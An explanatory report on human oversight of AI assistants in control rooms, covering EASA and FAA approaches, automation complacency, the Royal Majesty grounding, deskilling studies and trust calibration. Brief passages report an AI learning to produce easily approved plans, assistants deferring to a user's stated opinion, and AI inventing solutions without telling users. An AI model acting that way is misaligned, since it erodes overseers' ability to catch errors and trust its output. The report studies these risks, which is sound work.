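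Operators cannot easily judge developers by themselves, because developers know much more about how the system works, what they designed it to do and which safety checks they have done. Manzini and colleagues therefore call for evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside bodies such as regulators. They expect this evidence to reduce how much users need to trust, but regard it as a sign of trustworthiness, not proof.

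### EASA's case for a teammate

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI into four levels by its relationship with the person using it. Level 0 automates the gathering and analysis of information, with no link to decisions. Level 1 supports people as they analyse information or make decisions. At Level 2, people and AI cooperate or collaborate, and the system takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

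The EASA guidance of March 2024 used the names "assistance to human" for Level 1 and "human-AI teaming" for Level 2. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide on a website about drone rules, gives an example for each of their subdivisions:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | AI-enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggested routes |
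| 2A | Makes directed decisions automatically | Autopilot adjustments under supervision |
| 2B | Collaborates under supervision | Managing several air traffic control tasks |

If EASA's scheme applied to dispatch, an assistant that suggests a call's priority would be at Level 1B. ARS would resemble Level 2, because it sets routes automatically while a signaller oversees it. The FAA would call ARS automation with some control authority, which it also permits. The two regulators can therefore call the same system different things. A "teammate" in EASA's sense doesn't need to talk or have a human name.

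The argument for treating the assistant as a teammate is that an operator has to coordinate with a system that acts, which is easy to overlook when thinking of it as a tool. The 2024 guidance lists managing shared operational authority among the challenges of AI. A signaller who leaves ARS to run the rest of the area during disruption is dividing the work with the software. Whether the signaller calls ARS a tool or a teammate, this works well only if the signaller knows what ARS is about to do and ARS has current information about late trains and closed track.

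EASA's idea of teaming does not require operators to treat the system as a person. The agency often uses the word "trustworthiness", by which it means the evidence and design features that make a system fit for use. It warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's output. In slides on the ethics of AI, EASA says that developers should ensure that Level 2 systems carry no risk of creating attachment or manipulating the user's behaviour. In another presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller notes that EASA has moved over-reliance from its ethics guidance to its human-factors guidance, which also covers how people and systems work together.

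In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It is also concerned that AI may stop giving answers at the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or invent solutions without telling the user.

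This is stricter than the FAA's position, which allows AI to control specific functions. The pilots' association also wants people to have ultimate responsibility at all times, while the FAA wants the designer to take more of it as automation does more of the work. The two positions on responsibility are compatible if the pilot answers for decisions and the designer for the equipment. They are harder to reconcile when a pilot follows wrong advice that nobody in the cockpit could have recognized as wrong.

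### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA says the draft responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but the closing date in EASA's consultation list is 10 March 2026, four months after publication.

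The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl, the draft's human-factors section requires developers to provide "operational explainability", so that operators can see why a system made a recommendation. For example, an air traffic control assistant that suggests how to keep two aircraft apart would have to explain its reasoning clearly and let the controller override it instantly. The system must also support shared situational awareness, so that the person and the system work from the same picture of what is happening. It must allow tasks to move between them as conditions change, and help to manage errors.

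These requirements would address some of signallers' problems with ARS. A shared picture would include the track closure that the signaller knows about but the software does not. Moving tasks between the signaller and the software would give the signaller a proper way to hand over quiet parts of the area during disruption. However, developers may not be able to meet these requirements. For example, a language model can produce a clear explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

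The draft excludes systems that could fail catastrophically or that learn during use. EASA told Halldale it expects systems to learn offline and developers to introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. EASA's teammate would therefore be a fixed assistant. It would be an unusual team member, because working with someone for a year would not by itself teach the model anything about how that person works.

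A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. At the beginning of December 2026, it was not among the newest entries in EASA's list of public consultations, and EASA's September conference paper discussed the first proposal without mentioning a second. However, EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains that the agency consults only member states, experts and other selected groups on some drafts, and publishes those drafts separately. A second draft could have gone to such a group without appearing in the public list.

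In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its guidance to Level 3, where the person may be in another place or not present at all (EASA, 2026). Approval of such systems may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 system to be approved before 2035. He advises training organisations to focus on Level 1 for now.

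### What each view asks of an operator

Suppose an assistant suggests a low priority for a call on a noisy line. A dispatcher who follows the FAA's approach would treat the suggestion as an instrument reading. If the developer has warned that the assistant performs badly on noisy lines, the dispatcher would decide without it. A dispatcher who thinks of the assistant as a teammate might ask for its reasons, tell it what the caller said under the noise, and consider its revised answer.

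The second approach is better if the assistant lacked a fact that the dispatcher can supply. It can also make agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose there are only two possible priorities, the dispatcher is right 85 per cent of the time, the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will both be right in 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.5 per cent, so when they agree, they will be right 76.5/78, or about 98 per cent, of the time. But if the dispatcher gives an opinion first and the assistant repeats it, they will always agree and still be right only 85 per cent of the time.

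An assistant may defer to a dispatcher's opinion, much as a junior pilot may defer to a captain. The dispatcher can reduce this problem by getting the assistant's answer before offering an opinion, and by adding facts about the call without saying which priority seems right. This keeps some of the benefit of teamwork without assuming that the assistant will defend its answer as a good colleague would.

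The views also differ on what operators should learn. The FAA's approach focuses mainly on knowing the system's modes, limits and malfunctions. Teaming adds practice in working with the system, such as handing over tasks, checking that it has current information and taking work back before the situation becomes urgent. Signallers using ARS need both kinds of skill. The FAA objects to describing the software as a member of the crew, but its argument doesn't rule out teaching the second kind.

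The two regulators differ less in practice than in vocabulary. The FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, along with companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon. Both regulators want to begin with less critical uses, and neither is ready to approve safety-critical AI that keeps learning while in use. Under either approach, an operator who finds a fault should work around it and report it.

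Both also depend on the operator being able to notice a problem and step in. EASA's conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether that person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

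## The view that operators cannot be the main safeguard

Some researchers argue that the role automation leaves to operators is often unrealistic, and that better training or a better attitude would only partly fix it. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, before modern AI, and later sceptics still start from her paper.

### What automation leaves to people

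Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge points out that the remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. Operators mostly end up monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who used to control the plant by hand but has since only watched a machine do it may have become a beginner again. They are also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

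The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly gets no such preparation and must act on very little information.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep monitoring a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

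If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator also cannot check those decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A signaller can spot a strange route set by ARS, for example, but cannot redo the calculations behind it.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. An employer who expects a reliable assistant to reduce training costs could therefore be wrong.

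Her paper argues from earlier studies and does not test these claims in a new experiment. She does not want to remove people altogether, but where a failure develops too fast for anyone to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

### Why steady performance can weaken monitoring

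Complacency, in this research, means monitoring a machine less closely because it has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on it with 40 people. In a simple flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation looked for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

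In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe using this design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. In one condition the automation's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5 per cent) for half of the participants and 9 (56.25 per cent) for the other half. In the other condition it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. All the participants knew that the automation was imperfect.

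Both groups did about equally well for the first ten minutes. After that, people whose automation varied were significantly better at catching the malfunctions it missed, and after 40 minutes they were catching more than 80 per cent. Detection stayed low among those whose automation was constant, as in the questionnaire experiment described earlier.

The automation was equally reliable on average in the two conditions, so the difference came from the people. More frequent failures alone do not explain it, because under constant reliability, people with the less reliable automation did no better than those with the more reliable one. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others.

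The researchers had predicted this result from the idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way. This matters for a fixed assistant because its performance is likely to stay steady as long as the work does. Signallers regularly see the limits of ARS because it does badly during disruption. Dispatchers would have fewer reminders of the limits of an assistant that gets the same share of call priorities right week after week.

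Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the tool. If an assistant catches a share r of all dangers, and the operator catches a share d of those it misses, the share that gets past both is:

(1 − r)(1 − d)

Suppose an assistant catches 90 per cent of dangers and the operator catches 80 per cent of the rest, so that 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2) get through. If a new version catches 95 per cent but the operator relaxes and catches only 40 per cent of the rest, 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6) get through, so the better assistant has made the overall result worse.

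The experiments do not show that this happens in control rooms. Each participant worked for only two hours in total, and the automation failed far more often than a safety tool should. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could still be a problem after automation that had been more than 99 per cent reliable fails completely, but the researchers did not test this.

The 1993 paper also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. The problem therefore seems to arise when people have to do other work at the same time. Control rooms can seldom avoid this, since a major reason for installing an assistant is to free the operator for other work.

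The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available information. This bias can lead people to miss a problem that the machine has not flagged or to follow wrong advice. Other researchers have tested the second error by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

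### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty*, mentioned earlier as a case of misplaced trust, shows how these problems can combine. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. According to its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition.

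The autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. When the receiver lost its satellite data, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning becomes less accurate as wind and current push the ship sideways. The receiver signalled the change with one second of quiet chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but no alarm was connected. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but all testified that they had not seen them.

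The autopilot kept following the false positions, and the officers plotted the same positions on their chart every hour. A second, independent navigation system, Loran-C, used radio signals from land. The officers treated it mainly as a backup in case the GPS failed.

At about 6.45 pm on 10 June, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he concluded it was the buoy. When the ship's master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said they had passed it. He did not mention that nobody had seen it, and the master did not ask whether anyone had.

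The second officer took over at 8 pm and soon reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. About half an hour later, a lookout reported a yellow light, and then both lookouts reported several high red lights. Nantucket has radio towers with flashing red lights, but the island is about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, and ships in the lanes generally cannot see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At about 8.42 pm, a fishing boat tried to warn the cruise ship by radio that it was in an unusual place for such a large vessel, but did not get the message across.

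The master then asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. The second officer said he had, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might not have picked up the buoy. The master visited the bridge twice that evening and checked the chart and the radar map. Both showed the ship on course because both used the GPS positions. After the master's second visit, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the second officer took no action.

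At about 10.20 pm, the ship suddenly veered. The second officer switched to manual steering, and the master ran to the bridge, turned on another radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

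The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The equipment had seemed reliable, its failure was easy to miss, and the officers had minutes to decide what to do once they realized something was wrong. The master's checks added little because the chart and the map repeated the same error. But the crew had plenty of evidence that the ship was off course. People noticed the lights and the water, but the officer in charge discounted what they told him.

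The NTSB's finding of probable cause lists the officers' over-reliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It also lists the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. None of the four officers whose careers the NTSB describes had served on a ship with such a system before, and the second officer had stood watch alone after three weeks of on-the-job training. Better training and equipment might therefore have prevented the accident without replacing the officers as the main safeguard.

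### Whether people lose their skills

A recent medical study tested Bainbridge's claim that skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The doctors still worked without it on some days, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after the AI was introduced.

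The study covered 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a small or a large effect.

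This was an observational study, and the AI may not have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

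A larger trial in Norway did not find lasting harm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
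|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results at the start. But the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, and three found them more often.

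Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the researchers took their measurements at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to stop using an assistant, but it would be less reassuring for a control room whose assistant fails mid-shift, because the operators would immediately have to work unaided, with the habits they had formed while using it.

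Other findings count against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but warn that doctors may have improved for other reasons over so long a period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later examinations, but they assessed only six doctors.

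### The sceptical case against overseeing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement, make the old problems harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that the design of current agents prevents effective oversight and weakens the abilities it depends on.

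On this view, the person overseeing an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, and judge whether each proposed action is safe. Agents produce plans, reasoning and records faster than anyone can review them. Many also ask for permission repeatedly, which leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they are approving. The overseer also gets less practice at the underlying task and so becomes worse at judging the agent's work.

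Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the system may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. A fixed assistant cannot learn this during a shift, but the next version could if its developer trains it on approvals from the field.

This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports by programmers and from studies of tasks such as essay writing. Those findings may not apply to trained dispatchers who follow set procedures. The Norwegian trial also counts against the claim that using AI always erodes skill. The argument about volume and speed is more convincing, because even a fully skilled operator cannot review more material than there is time to read.

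Mitchell and colleagues do not want to give up on oversight. They propose that developers and employers support it in several ways:

- Overseers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent needs explicit approval only for actions that require human judgement, while software checks whatever it can.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give people a break or more training if they miss them.
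- Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Employers don't reward people for approving as much as possible, and don't assign oversight to anyone who benefits from approval.

They have not tested this package, and parts of it carry risks. They acknowledge that tracking how people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance. Planting errors could also backfire, since Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system if someone artificially increases how often it fails. Planting errors only in training sessions could reduce this risk, although people may be more alert when they know they are training.

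European law already relies on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including tools that classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the requirements, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

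The developer has to design the system so that people can do these things, and the employer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sceptics object that being aware of a bias may not prevent it. If the review of complacency and automation bias is right that training and instructions are not enough, an employer could meet the requirement on awareness and still have operators who follow wrong advice. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

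### Whether practice and redesigned work can help

The main reply to the sceptics is that employers can keep operators effective by changing how they work. Bainbridge herself suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever managers were absent, much as the bored signaller switched off ARS. Managers may see this as misuse of the equipment, but it could help preserve operators' skills.

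Some experimental evidence supports alternating between manual and automated control. In the other experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people do three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, and then by hand again. The participants repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task generally helped them with the others, and they showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. But ten minutes is too short for much skill to fade, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold after longer periods of automation.

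The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that alternating between work with and without AI may not be enough. The doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Alternating may need to include feedback on what people missed, since Bainbridge thought that operators develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results.

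Practice can help an operator who has to take over, but it does not make them notice that they need to. Changing the task would probably work better for that. People in the 1993 experiments detected failures well when monitoring was their only task, which suggests giving somebody protected time to monitor, at least during risky periods. Doing this all the time would be expensive, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit would still apply.

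A cheaper option is to have equipment do the checks that people do badly. The autopilot system on the *Royal Majesty* received positions from both GPS and Loran-C but was designed to use only one at a time. Software that compared the two and sounded a loud alarm when they disagreed could have alerted the crew without anyone watching a small screen. The officers would still have had to work out which position was right, and someone would have had to test the alarm.

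## Whether operators can learn where a fixed tool fails

Few people can watch all day for any error a machine might make, but watching for one particular error is much easier. A signaller who has seen ARS run early empty trains into a station knows to check those trains and can worry less about the others. A fixed assistant suits this kind of learning because its errors may recur in the same kinds of cases until the developer releases a new version.

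In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. An operator who knew exactly where it lay would follow the assistant when it was right and decide alone when it was wrong. Real operators have only a mental model of this boundary, and if the model is wrong, they may follow bad advice or override good advice. They may also have different information from the assistant. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking their medicine when the electronic record doesn't show it. Errors that follow a pattern in the record can therefore look random to the doctor, and errors that look random in the record can follow a pattern the doctor is able to see.

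### A game about an assistant's errors

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how people learn an AI's error boundary. Players decide whether each box-like object on an assembly line is defective. They can accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The game generates the right answers at random, so players can't get better at spotting defects and can improve only by learning when Marvin fails.

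Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a version in which Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time at first. Always accepting then earns nothing on average:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

At Marvin's accuracy, accepting an answer and computing it oneself have the same expected payoff, so knowing the average doesn't help a player choose between them. A player who knew exactly when Marvin is wrong would accept the 80 right answers in every 100, compute the other 20, and earn $3.20.

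The researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition. On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on. One player had a Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones and learned to override those too. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake on a red one. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

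Players scored higher when the boundary was simple. For example, a Marvin that failed only on red squares was easier to work with than one that also failed on small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Players' learning also depended on how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. In some conditions Marvin was wrong on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule, but never on any others. Players still improved, although they found it harder to trust Marvin when it was right. In another condition Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that did not. The share of players making the best choice stayed close to half throughout, so they learned almost nothing.

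The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the rule was still the best policy, but it earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean. Players who followed this policy would have lost 16 cents about one time in seven.

Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer models whose errors are simple and consistent. In a later paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. This agrees with Lee and See's suggestion about simpler machines.

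Operators who understand where an assistant fails may also be able to keep it out of those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner before switching the AI on. A signaller does something similar by setting one route early so that ARS doesn't make a choice it tends to get wrong.

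The game is a favourable setting for learning because players found out at once whether Marvin had been right, the relevant features were visible, and one answer in five was wrong. The researchers also removed the results of the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not trying, which probably removed some who tried and did not learn. What players had learned could also hurt their performance if an update changed where Marvin failed.

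### What signallers know about ARS

Signallers on the British railway provide a test of whether experienced operators can learn where a real tool fails. In the 2018 study that found neutral overall trust in ARS, Balfe and colleagues watched signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, all between 4.30 and 6 pm, and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Three signallers happened to be on duty for two observations, so the sample was 21 people, all of whom had worked with ARS for at least five years.

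ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers depend on experience to decide when to step in. The table shows how they spent their time.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Quiet time (not signalling) | 22% | 4% | 66% |

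Signallers sat up and watched closely for an average of 13 seconds at a time, often between interventions. When less was happening, they sat back and watched for an average of 27 seconds. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes. Balfe and colleagues suggest that sitting back may help signallers manage effort effectively, because they often went straight from it to making an intervention. These findings are more hopeful than those of the laboratory studies of complacency, although the observers could not tell how much signallers took in while sitting back.

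After each observation, the signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The answers show that signallers had learned roughly when ARS performs poorly. They all agreed that it performs well under normal conditions and strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. They were more sure of what ARS is doing than of why it makes particular decisions, and they differed widely on whether they could predict it.

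Balfe and colleagues then grouped signallers by how much they intervened, comparing only those who worked at the same workstation and so handled nearly identical traffic. After excluding repeat observations and two sessions with significant disruption, they had eight people in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. Those in the low group were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for overall trust, for whether ARS functions as it should and for the information it gives about its intentions. Those in the high group were more likely to call ARS very unpredictable. The groups did not differ on whether ARS is competent. Laboratory studies had usually found that reliability and competence influence trust most, but understanding separated these two groups most clearly.

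This fits the optimistic view. A signaller who knows what ARS is about to do has less need to step in than one who doesn't, even if they agree about how good it is overall. But the evidence is thin. Balfe and colleagues compared high and low groups on 19 statements for three activities (monitoring, intervening and quiet time), which makes 57 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about three would appear significant by chance if there were no real differences. They found nine, more than chance would normally produce, but none would remain significant after the strictest standard correction for so many tests. The answers also overlap, since someone who finds ARS easy to understand will probably not call it unpredictable.

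The signallers rated their own understanding of ARS, and the study didn't test that understanding or measure whether their interventions were right. A signaller who seldom intervened may have known which odd-looking moves would work out, or may have let more bad moves through. Signallers may also come to understand ARS by leaving it alone, rather than leave it alone because they understand it. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although both days were reportedly running smoothly, so a single 90-minute session may be a poor guide to a person's habits.

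More than half of the observations involved no problems, and only three involved major ones. The study therefore mainly shows how signallers behave in situations that ARS handles well.

### When failures are rare

Signallers see ARS struggle fairly often. Many safety tools should fail much less often, and then experience teaches more slowly.

Suppose a tool fails with probability p on each use and the failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is:

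(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 uses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Most operators who had used it 500 times would therefore have seen no failures, and they could not distinguish it from a tool that never fails.

The same formula gives the most that a perfect record can prove. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run of n uses would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

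p ≈ 3/n

After 500 uses without a failure, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the tool fails less than about once in 167 uses. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. A dispatcher who gets 50 suggestions a shift would need 60 shifts to see that many.

A fixed tool's consistency does not make its first failure appear any sooner. If an assistant always misjudges one kind of call, and that kind makes up one call in 1,000, a dispatcher has a 61 per cent chance of handling 500 calls without meeting one. Consistency helps after the first failure, because the assistant will misjudge the next such call in the same way. But a dispatcher can rarely tell from one failure which feature of the call caused it. The player who learned about small circles needed several errors to rule out colour, and Marvin made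 one about every five rounds. At one failure in 1,000 calls, seeing five errors would take an average of 5,000 calls.

Conditions are often worse in practice than in this calculation. If the dispatcher finds out about only half of the failures, the chance of noticing none in 500 uses rises from 61 to 78 per cent. Failures may also cluster. The bound applies only to the mix of cases that produced the record, so 500 suggestions on ordinary nights give little evidence of how the tool will perform in a flood, when callers, call volumes and background noise all change together.

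### What pooled records add

Pooling the experience of many operators makes rare failures visible. Suppose 40 dispatchers each use the same version of this assistant 500 times. In those 20,000 uses, they can expect about 20 failures. About 24 of the dispatchers will have seen none, 12 will have seen one and 4 will have seen two or more, so hardly any of them could spot a pattern alone. Somebody who compared all 20 cases might notice that 15 involved a caller reporting on behalf of someone else.

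Pooling failure reports works well for a fixed assistant because every operator is testing the same model. This holds only while they have the same version and similar settings, so the record has to include both. Someone also has to log the successes, or at least count the uses, because a file of complaints doesn't show whether 20 failures came from 200 calls or 20,000. Those two failure rates need very different responses. If 15 of the failures involved third-party callers, that suggests a particular weakness when such callers make up 5 per cent of calls, but not when they make up 75 per cent.

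Developers can tell operators what the records show. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users "behavior descriptions" of how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. A one-line description could warn a new dispatcher about a weakness that would otherwise take years to discover.

### Whether feedback changes what people believe

Seeing an error helps operators only if they learn from it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this kind of learning in 240 adults in the United States. Participants used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials, in which participants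 decided whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark for how far a belief should move, which amounts to Guo and Yang's formula with a weight of 1 for both successes and failures. If someone starts with belief p₀ and holds it as firmly as if they had already seen S results, then after c right answers and f wrong ones the belief should be:

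(S × p₀ + c)/(S + c + f)

A person who starts at 70 per cent with S equal to 10 should lower that belief to 7/13, or 54 per cent, after three wrong answers in a row. Where possible, the researchers worked out S for each participant and task by asking beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, so the benchmark was largely each person's own standard. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark required, which would leave the person in the example at about 62 per cent.

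Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Each extra 10 points of belief at the end of one task raised the starting belief in the next by 3 to 4 points. Someone who finished the picture questions at 90 rather than 50 would begin the grammar task 12 to 16 points higher, although the assistant was worst at grammar. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational standard, which seems too strict for real products, because a developer whose product does one task well may well be better than average at others. But the result is a concern for a control room where one assistant translates calls, writes summaries and suggests priorities. Dispatchers can check a summary against what they heard and may see hundreds of good ones, which would raise their trust in the suggested priorities without showing whether those are right.

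Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average combined two very different patterns. Participants did not change their estimate at all after 67.3 per cent of trials, but when they did, they moved it by about 95 per cent of what the benchmark required. They were more likely to change it when the result clashed strongly with what they had believed.

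Some participants never changed their estimate during the 30 trials, and their average error was 29.5 points at both the beginning and the end of a task. Everyone else's error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Participants' knowledge of AI, general trust in automation and confidence did not clearly explain whose estimates stayed flat over a task.

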